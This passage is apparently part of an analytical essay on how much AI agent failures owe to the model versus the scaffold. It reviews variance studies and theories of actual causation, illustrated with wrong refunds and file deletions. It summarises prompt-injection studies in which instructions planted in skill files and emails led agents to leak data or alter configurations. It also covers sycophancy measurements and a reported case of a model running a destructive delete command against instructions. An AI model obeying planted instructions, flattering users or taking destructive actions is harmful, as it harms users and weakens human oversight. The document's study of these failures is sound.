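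Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment in a single case, and argues that analysis of variance also fails to measure the strength of causes across a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes some of Lewontin's own examples for blurring effects, which are differences between averages, with measurable factors such as a particular gene. Similarly, an experiment on agents can show that one scaffold's average is 20 points worse than another's without showing which of a hundred differences between the two programs is responsible.

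The shares can help someone predict scores within a fixed pool of models and scaffolds, or decide whether to use the next thousand runs to test more models or more scaffolds.

### Unsafe answers and unsafe actions

The largest safety experiment of this kind measured models' answers, not agents' actions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models four safety tests, covering social bias, truthfulness, mistaken refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed). The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the results. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

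Averaged over models and tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The type of scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of test for 15.1%. The scaffold's share is small partly because the variance is measured across single answers, each either safe or unsafe, so a scaffold that produces one more unsafe answer in every 14 can look negligible.

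The averages hide much larger differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points. But on the same questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's view fell by 16.8 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. Across all the tests, Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points with map-reduce and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 gained 0.9. Among the five models with results on all four tests, Llama 4 scored lowest when the models answered directly and second highest with map-reduce.

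These differences between models are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). They also remain when Gringras leaves out Opus 4.6, which helped build the evaluation software.

The meaning of these differences is less clear. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up, so the separate calls answered an open-ended question. In a companion experiment with five models, 33.7% of answers to multiple-choice sycophancy questions resisted the user's view, compared with 53.3% when the same questions were open-ended. Gringras had to score the two formats differently, so that gap may come partly from the scoring. Map-reduce may therefore have changed the test more than it changed the models' tendency to flatter. That would still matter to a company using map-reduce, since its customers would receive the changed answers.

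Evidence about unsafe actions is thinner. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in 120 simulated workspaces and counted how often the agent completed the harmful action, such as leaking data or altering a configuration file. Five models running in the OpenClaw scaffold did so in 40.0% to 75.0% of cases. The safest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ran in two other scaffolds. Its rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The range across models (35.0 points) was about four times the range across scaffolds (8.6 points). But the other four models ran only in OpenClaw and might have responded quite differently to the other scaffolds. With 120 cases per scaffold, chance could also explain much of the 8.6-point gap.

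The most effective kind of attack on Sonnet 4.6 depended on the scaffold. In OpenClaw, the model was most vulnerable to instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a job. These attacks succeeded 55.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for instructions in emails. In Nanobot, email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks, at 62.5% compared with 50.0%.

An agent's components can interact strongly in their effect on one outcome, such as unsafe actions, and hardly at all in their effect on another, such as task completion. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, switched two scaffold additions, "skills" and "meta", on and off. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their effects on the rate of completed tasks were roughly additive. With the same model in Google's Gemini CLI, skills led to more unsafe actions and meta counteracted this, an interaction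 of −27.5 points on the rate of unsafe actions. With a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in OpenClaw, skills alone added 47 points to the rate of completed tasks and meta alone added 54, but having both was hardly better than having one (an interaction of −51 points). A builder who measured only completed tasks with Flash-Lite would have seen that meta helped the agent finish its work, but not that it also reduced the unsafe actions that came with skills.

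### Completing tasks

The strongest case that task success depends more on the scaffold than on the model comes from Zhang and colleagues' position paper on disclosing the harness. They ran three models in three scaffolds of their own on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice per pairing. The first scaffold had no retries, checking or history compression. The second added compression and retries, and the third added self-checks and rollback to an earlier state. Moving from the first scaffold to the third raised success by 8.5 to 13 points, depending on the model, while switching models within a scaffold changed it by at most 5 points. They report that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

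Liu and Han compared seven models in three finished products on the same benchmark, and their results suggest the opposite. On the 45 hardest problems, the average pass rate ranged from about 26% for the weakest model to 82% for the strongest. The three scaffolds' averages were within 1.5 points of each other, and each scaffold scored highest with at least one model.

The table below shows the contrast as shares of variance. The shares in the first two rows come from applying the refund calculation to the published scores, and they include run-to-run noise. The third row is the split that Wang and colleagues report.

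| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 100 coding problems | 3% | 88% | 9% | mixed in |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard coding problems | about 95% | under 1% | about 4% | mixed in |
| Wang and colleagues, 107 medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The results in the first two rows differ mostly because the studies chose different things to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They limit their thesis to models of comparable capability. Liu and Han used three mature products and seven models of very different strength. Neither design is wrong. A company choosing among the three best models for its first agent is in something like the situation Zhang and colleagues studied, while a company choosing between a cheap model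 and an expensive one is in the situation Liu and Han studied.

The choice of models can change the result within a single experiment. In Liu and Han's results on the hard problems, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had exactly the same average pass rate. If those had been the only two models, the model's share would have been 0%, the scaffold's 17% and the interaction's 83%. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on questions about long patient histories, where the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models with all five of their models and 1.45 times with three.

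Together, these ratios also count the interaction between model and scaffold twice. The usual way to measure the effect of scaffolds is to calculate the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, then average over models. Wang and colleagues prove that the result is the scaffold's own variance plus the whole interaction, and that the matching measure for models is the model's own variance plus the same interaction. For the refund agent, the two measures are 181 and 171.25, which add up to 130% of the total variance. The engineers who blamed different components for 37 and 38 points double-counted in much the same way.

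The proposition also implies that the factor with the larger measure has the larger separate effect, so Zhang and colleagues are right that scaffolds mattered more in their experiment. But their ratio of 7.8 is hard to interpret, because their figure for the variance between models, 2.37 squared points, consists of about 0.56 for the models and 1.81 for the interaction. About three quarters of the apparent effect of changing the model therefore depends on the scaffold. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

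In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds, three times on each task, for a total of 8,025 runs. Averaged over four kinds of medical work, the model accounted for the most variation, but the shares differed considerably between kinds. For long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. For workflows over clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40%. Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent delivered an answer before the run ended. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, when every scaffold produced an answer with a given model, the scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

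Other comparisons also found small average differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Within a model, success differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so the scaffold could matter a great deal for cost.

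*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the model vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private coding tasks. The vendor's scaffold was 1.25 points worse with Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points better with GPT-5.5, both well within noise. With Opus 4.8, however, the vendor's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from company repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest problems, so the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, and the contest set is small, so the result needs a fresh test. If it holds up, even a statement about one model in one scaffold would need to name the kind of task.

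### A preregistered test of the interaction

An interaction between model and scaffold is easy to doubt if researchers notice it only after seeing the data. Starace (2026) published the hypotheses for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a plan before carrying it out.

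Starace compared a statistical model in which each scaffold has the same effect on every language model with one that lets the effects differ. The second fit the data clearly better (p < 0.0001). Starace found this again after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, and after restricting the analysis to questions that every pairing of language model and scaffold had completed.

Starace had also predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The prediction would have been most useful for harder questions, since people are likely to give the strongest models the hardest work.

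The 28-point gap excludes the runs spoiled by the software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser in place of their web search and no text editor, so its poor result with Opus 4.7 may reflect the tools as much as the way the scaffold organises the work. Even with these qualifications, the results don't support a single scaffold effect for all models, because GPT-5.5 ran with the same scaffolds and tools and its gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

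### When the ranking of models changes

An interaction does not always change which model is better. In the refund example it accounts for 30% of the variance, yet the eager model is worse in both scaffolds. Someone choosing a model can rely on that ranking, even though the size of the difference depends on the scaffold. If the ranking reverses between scaffolds, "the better model" has no meaning until someone names the scaffold.

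Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of models across pairs of scaffolds, and in six of nine comparisons the model that led in one scaffold trailed in the other. GPT-5.4, for instance, beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the bare scaffold and lost to it by 2 points in the most elaborate one. But three of the six reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt out of 200, and in all six at least one of the two leads is 2.5 points or less. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten reruns of an unchanged agent on the same benchmark differed by up to 6 points. The reversals are therefore good evidence that these three models are too close to rank, but weak evidence that the right ranking depends on the scaffold.

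The scaffolds' rankings give firmer examples. In Liu and Han's data, OpenCode trails mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.8-27B and leads it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the 90% intervals for both gaps lie well away from zero. However, the first gap comes from a set of 445 problems and the second from the 45 hard ones. On the larger set, OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek was under 2 points. Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold reliably wins particular problems. When only one of two scaffolds solved a problem in each of two successive runs, the same scaffold won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. When they compared two models instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. On these tasks, a scaffold's apparent advantage on a particular problem was mostly luck.

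Anyone who writes "a better model would have avoided this" in a failure report is assuming some ranking of models. That assumption is harmless when one model clearly leads in every scaffold the company might use. But if the best model depends on the scaffold, the statement is true for some scaffolds and false for others, and more runs will only make that clearer.

### Components inside one scaffold

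The scaffold is itself a collection of parts, so the factorial method also works inside it. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (asking the model to evaluate its own work). With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on questions that require combining several facts, a formula that adds up one fixed effect per component accounts for 91.6% of the variance. Adding terms for pairs of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations not used to fit it. Liu concludes that builders can assess each component independently.

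The details of the same experiment count against that advice. Most of the variance comes from the difference between scaffolds with tools, which averaged a score of 0.204, and scaffolds without them, which averaged 0.043. Any formula that captures this difference will fit well. But once a builder has decided to include tools, whether another component helps or hurts can depend on the model. In the first full sweep, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072, but raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from the same family, by 0.072. On school mathematics problems, the small model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection together, answering 43% correctly, compared with 24% with all five components and 22% with tools alone.

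Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the fact-combining questions, by contrast, stayed between 0.395 and 0.398 however many components Liu added, so the large effects may be typical of weaker models. Liu repeated the runs enough times to measure noise only for the small Llama model.

Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time from a scaffold they had built for the purpose, and found similar dependence with more capable models. On hospital administration tasks in a web browser, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 18 points, and the model gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate did not fall on the same tasks. When they hid the tools behind a search function, Qwen found each tool but then tried to call it by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. The success rate did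 not change, but the runs used three times as many tokens.

A variance analysis that treated each scaffold as a whole would have reduced all of this to a single number for the interaction. To decide what to repair, an engineer needs to know that this model calls tools by name and that this scaffold refuses such calls.

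## What counts as a cause of one failed run

Variance shares and interaction contrasts describe many runs, but after an incident the shop's owner usually asks about one, such as why this customer got money on Tuesday that the shop did not owe. Philosophers call causation in a particular case actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts claims about particular events, such as that faulty brakes caused an accident, with general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

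On the simplest reading of the refund table, 36 of the 40 wrong refunds in every 100 runs needed both the eager model and the missing approval step. Tuesday's refund is probably one of those 36, in which case both components are but-for causes. But it could be one of the other four, and the log might look the same either way. To tell which, the investigator has to know what would have happened in that run if one thing had been different.

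### Lewis's counterfactual theory

The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on such what-if statements in *Causation* (1973). An event *e* depends causally on an event *c* if both happened and *e* would not have happened without *c*. To judge what would have happened, we consider the situations without *c* that most resemble the actual one. For Tuesday's refund, we keep the customer, the complaint and the model's request, and add only the approval step. If the member of staff would have refused the request, the refund depended on the step being missing.

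Resemblance is a vague standard, and Lewis accepted that its vagueness "does infect causation". If the eager model had not sent the refund, it might have asked for the order number, refused or refunded half, and a different model might have done something else. Choosing among these alternatives is the single-run version of choosing a reference configuration.

Lewis then defined a cause as any event connected to the outcome by a chain of such dependences. In the PocketOS incident, the credential mismatch prompted the model's delete command, and the command destroyed the database. If each event depended on the one before it, the mismatch and the command are both causes of the loss. Lewis wanted a "broad and nondiscriminatory" concept, and he did not try to explain why people single out one cause as "the" cause.

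He also assumed a deterministic world and doubted that his analysis could yet handle every kind of chance. This matters for agents because a model's reply is a random draw. It may be plainly true that Tuesday's refund would not have gone out if the shop had required approval. But it is at best very probable that the refund would not have gone out if the shop had used the cautious model, since that model also sends wrong refunds in 3% of its runs without approval.

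### When nothing passes the but-for test

In the second fictional shop, the model ignores the refund policy and the scaffold supplies an outdated one. Either fault alone is enough to cause a wrong refund, so when both are present, neither is a but-for cause, although the refund certainly had causes. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them.

Preemption is less symmetrical. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder at noon and the model deletes a sales file that it should have kept. A clean-up was scheduled to delete everything in the folder at one o'clock. At two, a colleague needs the file and it is gone. The model's act is not a but-for cause of the file being missing at two, because the clean-up would have deleted it anyway. The clean-up schedule isn't one either, because the model would have deleted the file without it. But the log shows that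 the model removed the file.

Lewis tried to solve this with chains of dependence, which works when the real cause also disables the spare one. If the model's command had cancelled the clean-up as well as deleting the file, a glitch that stopped only the deletion would have saved the file. The missing file would then depend on the deletion, and the deletion on the command. But in the example the clean-up stays on the schedule. It would have removed the file if anything between noon and one had spared it, so the missing file doesn't depend on any step in between, and there is no chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised his theory because of doubts about preemption.

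A narrower outcome, the file's absence at half past twelve, does depend on the model. But the colleague didn't need the file then, so explaining that absence doesn't answer the colleague's question.

### Structural equations

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. The definition describes a situation with variables and equations that link them. For a refund among the 36, three variables are enough. *E* is 1 if the shop uses the eager model, *N* is 1 if there is no approval step, and *R* is 1 if a wrong refund goes out. The equation is

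*R* = min(*E*, *N*)

which makes *R* equal to 1 only when *E* and *N* both are. The equation works like an assignment in a programming language. Changing *E* or *N* can change *R*, but clawing back the money would not change the model or add an approval step. Factors outside the equations, such as the owner's decisions, fix the values of *E* and *N*. The random draw behind the model's reply can go with these outside factors, which lets us treat one recorded run as deterministic.

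The other four failures have different equations. Two required only the missing step (*R* = *N*), one required only the eager model (*R* = *E*), and one would have happened anyway (*R* = 1). Each equation is a claim about what would happen if someone changed a variable, so an investigator can get it wrong.

Halpern's modified definition has three conditions for *X* = *x* to be an actual cause of an outcome *φ*, where *X* may be one variable or several.

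- AC1: *X* = *x* and *φ* both actually happened.
- AC2: There is another value *x′*, and a set *W* of other variables, such that *φ* would not have happened if *X* had been *x′* while the variables in *W* kept the values *w* that they actually had. In symbols, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*, where *M* is the set of variables and equations and *u* stands for the outside factors.
- AC3: No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions. Without this rule, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

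If *W* is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. The definition therefore keeps every but-for cause and can add others by holding the variables in *W* at their actual values.

### Three failed runs

For a refund among the 36, changing *E* to 0 makes *R* 0, and so does changing *N* to 0. So the eager model and the missing approval step are each a cause, and the definition does not rank them. The two together are not a further cause, because AC3 rules out a pair when either member alone meets AC2.

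For the second shop, let *I* be 1 if the model ignores the policy and *P* be 1 if the policy is outdated, so that *R* = max(*I*, *P*). Changing *I* to 0 leaves *R* at 1, whether or not we hold *P* at its actual value of 1, and the same is true with *I* and *P* swapped. Only changing both prevents the refund, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. The 2005 definition also allows some settings that never occurred. With a correct policy, the refund would depend on the model, and with an obedient model, it would depend on the policy, so each is a cause by itself. Halpern sees merit in both results. The 2005 version fits the habit of calling each a cause. The modified version separates failures that needed both faults from failures that needed only one, and an engineer needs that distinction to know whether one repair would have been enough.

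For the file, let *D* be 1 if the model deletes it, *S* be 1 if a clean-up is on the schedule, *C* be 1 if the clean-up deletes the file, and *F* be 1 if the file is missing at two. The clean-up deletes the file only if it runs and the file is still there, so *C* = min(*S*, 1 − *D*) and *F* = max(*D*, *C*). In the actual run, *D* and *S* were 1 and *C* was 0. If we hold *C* at its actual value of 0 and change *D* to 0, the file survives, so the model's act is a cause. The schedule does not pass the same test, because the model's deletion leaves the file missing whether or not a clean-up is scheduled.

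Halpern holds the clean-up at "deleted nothing" even while imagining that the file was still there for it to delete. He does so because the argument for blaming one candidate over another appeals to what actually happened, and the clean-up actually deleted nothing. The verdict explains the loss well but is a poor guide to what to fix, because the file would still have been gone by two if the company had blocked the model's command.

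The amounts involved can change what counts as a cause. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50, the two companies together are a cause, but neither is alone. The same could be true of a run that ends because its text exceeded the context limit, with the model's long replies and the scaffold's pasted documents in place of the two companies. The model and scaffold could behave identically in three products and get a different verdict in each because the context limits differ.

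### The choice of variables

In the file example, which cause an investigator identifies depends largely on the variable *C*. If the investigator leaves it out and writes *F* = max(*D*, *S*), the equation has the same form as the second shop's, and the cause becomes the model's act and the schedule together.

| Failure | Equation | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that needed both faults | *R* = min(*E*, *N*) | Model; missing approval | Model; missing approval |
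| Refund that needed either fault | *R* = max(*I*, *P*) | Model; outdated policy | Only the pair |
| Missing file, clean-up's action included | *F* = max(*D*, *C*) | Model's act | Model's act |
| Missing file, clean-up's action left out | *F* = max(*D*, *S*) | Model's act; schedule | Only the pair |

Few people would object to adding *C*, because it records something in the log, but other additions are more contentious. Suppose an investigator of the second shop wants to know whether the model was responsible, and adds a variable *Q* that is 1 when the outdated policy leads to a wrong refund without any help from the model. Then *R* = max(*I*, *Q*). The model ignored the policy in the actual run, so *Q* is 0. Holding *Q* at 0 and changing *I* to 0 prevents the wrong refund, so the model's fault is now a cause and the outdated policy isn't even part of one. A colleague who cares about the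 scaffold can add the mirror-image variable and get the opposite verdict. Both sets of equations are true of the shop and predict a wrong refund in the same cases.

Halpern gives a similar example with a fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. He regards the result as a strength, because putting such a variable into the model shows that we care whether the lightning was responsible. That is a fair defence, but it means the definition cannot settle an argument between two people who care about different things.

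The choice of variables also limits which causes a model can identify. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) points out that a model of a forest fire with no variable for lightning can never identify lightning as a cause. Likewise, an incident review that considers only the agent's tool calls can never identify the lack of an approval step as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that there is an objectively correct set of equations once someone has chosen suitable variables, but they give no method for deciding which variables are right.

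The definition is also open to dispute. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and argues only that this one is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified version but lists several later refinements, including a 2025 extension by the philosopher Sander Beckers to systems whose equations allow for chance. Such an extension would suit language models better than treating every random draw as fixed.

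### Why people still name one cause

For a refund among the 36, all the versions agree that there are two causes. People still name only one of them, saying "the model did it" or "there was no approval step". John Stuart Mill thought this was a mistake. He wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the everyday distinction between causes and background conditions. In that distinction, a cause typically departs from the ordinary course of events, so a dropped match causes a fire and the oxygen in the air is a background condition.

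Halpern and Hitchcock make that idea precise by adding to the 2005 definition a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, which includes laws, company policies and the way a machine is supposed to work. Every candidate cause has at least one witness, a situation in which the candidate is different and the outcome does not happen. A candidate counts as a cause only if some witness is at least as normal as what actually happened. One candidate is a better cause than another if its most normal witness ranks higher.

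The match is the cause because its witness is more normal than the oxygen's. A world with air and no lit match is ordinary, while a world where someone lights a match and there is no oxygen is very strange. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, a stray oxygen leak would be a good candidate for the cause.

For Tuesday's refund, the witness for the model is a shop with the cautious model and still no approval step. The witness for the scaffold is a shop with the eager model and an approval step. Someone who expects models to check orders before paying, and sees nothing unusual in software that pays at once, will find the first shop more normal and blame the model. Someone who expects any system that handles money to have an approval step, and expects models to make mistakes, will find the second shop more normal and blame the scaffold. Both can accept that *R*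 = min(*E*, *N*), and further testing of the agent would not settle their disagreement.

The missing approval step raises another problem because it is an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who fails to water the flowers during a hot spell. Some philosophers say that only the heat killed the flowers, others that the neighbour's omission was equally a cause, and others that it was a lesser cause. On a fourth view, it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each view with a different ranking. If every omission were a full cause, all the other neighbours' failures to water the flowers would be causes too. Similarly, the causes of Tuesday's refund would include the missing approval step, the missing spending limit, the missing second reviewer and the bank's failure to query the payment. Builders avoid this by counting only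 the missing safeguards that a scaffold ought to have, which requires a view about what those are.

Normality can also explain why events early in a causal chain get less blame for the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock analyse an Irish case of 1877 in which a lit match set fire to rum aboard a ship. The ship burned, the insurer lost heavily, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death. On their analysis, the death depends on the match only if the rum, the other flammable material, the insurance and the executive's instability all stay in place, so every witness for the match is an unusual world. The insurer's loss is a better cause because fewer coincidences connect it to the death. Agents often take dozens of steps, so an early misreading of a file may get little blame for a disaster at the end, even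 if it would not have happened otherwise.

### Experiments on norms and causes

Psychologists have tested these ideas with short stories. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both of them, but on a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused it and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did, as Halpern and Hitchcock report. When Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When professors were also allowed to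 take pens, the assistant's rating was slightly higher, at 3.53 against 3.0 for the professor.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain this by saying that norms determine which alternatives seem relevant, and that people judge causes by thinking about those alternatives. They found the same pattern with norms about how machines and organisms should function, so it can occur even when no person has done anything wrong. That makes it more plausible that people judge software the same way, although none of these experiments involved AI agents.

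Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, tested whether one person's offence changes how people judge somebody else. In one of their experiments, with 240 participants recruited online, Billy and Suzy arrive at an office at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there. Billy is either supposed to be there or has been told to stay away. In one version the detector needs two people to go off, and in the other only one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Suzy caused the detector to go off.

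Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, used this story and three others but asked about Billy instead. They recruited 480 participants and analysed the answers of the 426 who understood the story. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| | Billy keeps the rule | Billy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Billy caused it, both people needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
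| Billy caused it, either person enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Suzy caused it, both people needed | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy caused it, either person enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |

When the outcome required both people's actions, Billy's offence raised his own rating and lowered Suzy's, although she did the same thing in both versions. When either person's action was enough, the offence lowered Billy's rating and did not change Suzy's. The results were similar when the departure was an unlikely event rather than an offence. In a game that required both heads and a high enough dice roll to win, participants rated the coin toss 5.19 when the roll was likely to succeed and 2.88 when it was unlikely to.

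People might exaggerate a wrongdoer's part because they want to blame the wrongdoer, but this explains only some of the results. Kominsky and colleagues found that the rule-keeper's rating fell even when the outcome was good, such as when emails containing viruses were accidentally deleted. A wish to blame also doesn't explain well why Billy's rating was lower when either person was enough to cause the outcome.

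Icard and colleagues offer a formula that predicts the pattern. They suppose that people imagine a candidate cause *C* as present with a probability *P*(*C*) that is higher the more normal it is, and as absent the rest of the time. When people imagine it absent, they check whether the outcome would disappear. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would still produce the outcome if the other condition, *A*, varied. The strength of *C* is then

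1 − *P*(*C*) + *P*(*C*)*P*(*A*) if the outcome needs both conditions, and

*P*(*C*) if either condition is enough.

Suppose an investigator thinks the eager model's behaviour is surprising, with a probability of 0.1, and missing approval steps are common, with a probability of 0.8. For a refund that needed both faults, the model's causal strength is 1 − 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.98 and the missing step's is 1 − 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.28. A colleague who swaps the two probabilities gets the two strengths swapped, and someone who assigns 0.5 to each gets 0.75 for both. For a refund that either fault would have produced, the first investigator gets a strength of 0.1 for the model and 0.8 for the scaffold, so the more common fault looks like the stronger cause.

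Icard and colleagues tested whether the ratings fit, but did not directly test whether people imagine situations this way. Critics also dispute how well theories of this kind match ordinary judgment. *Following the FAD* presents several variations on a simple story in which the ratings depart from Halpern and Hitchcock's account, and proposes a revision based on who seems responsible. People also treat a harmful act differently from the removal of a protection. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did, according to *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*. By analogy, a model that sends a wrong refund may attract more blame than an engineer who removed the approval step, regardless of the norms.

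### Can norms settle the matter?

The owner's question has an answer when everyone accepts the shop's manual as the standard. If the manual requires staff to approve every refund, then the scaffold didn't meet that requirement, the model behaved as such models usually do, and the missing approval step is the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this reasoning to a lawyer's. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend a view of what is normal, and opponents can criticise that view on rational grounds.

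The reply assumes that only one condition is abnormal. Suppose the model's developer has also published a standard that the model should check what a customer is owed before paying. The shop with the cautious model and the shop with the approval step are then each more normal than the other in one respect. Unless there is a special reason to weigh one standard more heavily, neither shop ranks above the other under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, so both conditions remain causes and neither is the better one. The PocketOS deletion is such a case for anyone who thinks both that an agent should obey an instruction against destructive commands and that a hosting company should ask for confirmation before erasing a volume.

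What usually happens can also conflict with what should happen, for example if many shops skip approval although every guide recommends it. In an experiment by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby (2009), participants read that professors always took pens against the rules and that assistants never took them although they were allowed to. Icard and colleagues report that most participants still blamed the professor, so people seem to give rules more weight than habits. But the pen story has one clear rule, and agents often have several or none. People who hold different standards also make different causal judgments. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people who carried out such acts had caused.

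Halpern and Hitchcock note that a rule such as "don't cause problems" cannot be used to identify a cause, since nobody can tell who broke it without first knowing who caused the problem. "A good model does not cause wrong refunds" and "a good scaffold stops a model from doing harm" have the same defect. An agreed standard has to describe conduct that someone could check without first deciding what caused the incident, such as looking up the order before paying a refund.

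Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes actual causation partly a matter of norms, and call it "the wrong place to look for objectivity". For them, the equations are the objective part. Lewis would instead count every condition on which the refund depended as a cause, and say that people merely choose which one to mention. On either view, the shop's investigators can establish by testing that the refund needed both the eager model and the missing approval step, but naming one of them as the cause also requires a standard.

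Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Learning from explanations*, argue that when a speaker names a cause, a listener can also learn what the speaker regards as normal. An engineer who reports that "the model caused the refund" suggests that missing approval steps are ordinary, and a reader who thinks otherwise may mistake the statement for a finding about the run. The engineer can avoid the confusion by stating the standard, as in "Given the shop's rule that staff approve every refund, the missing step caused this one." It may be equally true of the same refund that "given the developer's rule that the model checks every order, the model caused it."

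## Degrees of responsibility and numerical shares

An investigator may know that a wrong refund required both a model too quick to issue refunds and a missing approval step, and still want to know how much each contributed. Some methods score each cause separately, so the scores can add up to more or less than one. Others divide a fixed total among the causes, but each share then depends on how the investigator lists the parts.

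### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* begins with an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. Under the paper's definition of actual cause, an early version of Halpern and Pearl's, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, although no single vote is decisive. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is still a cause, but now each of their votes is decisive. A yes-or-no definition of cause does not distinguish his voters in the first election from those in the second.

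To separate them, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election, *N* is 0 and each of the six scores 1.

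For a refund that needed both the eager model and the missing approval step, either replacing the model or adding the step would have prevented it, so the model and the missing step each score 1. In the second shop, the model ignores the refund policy and the policy is also outdated. The model's fault would make a difference only if the policy were corrected first, so *N* is 1 and each fault scores 1/2.

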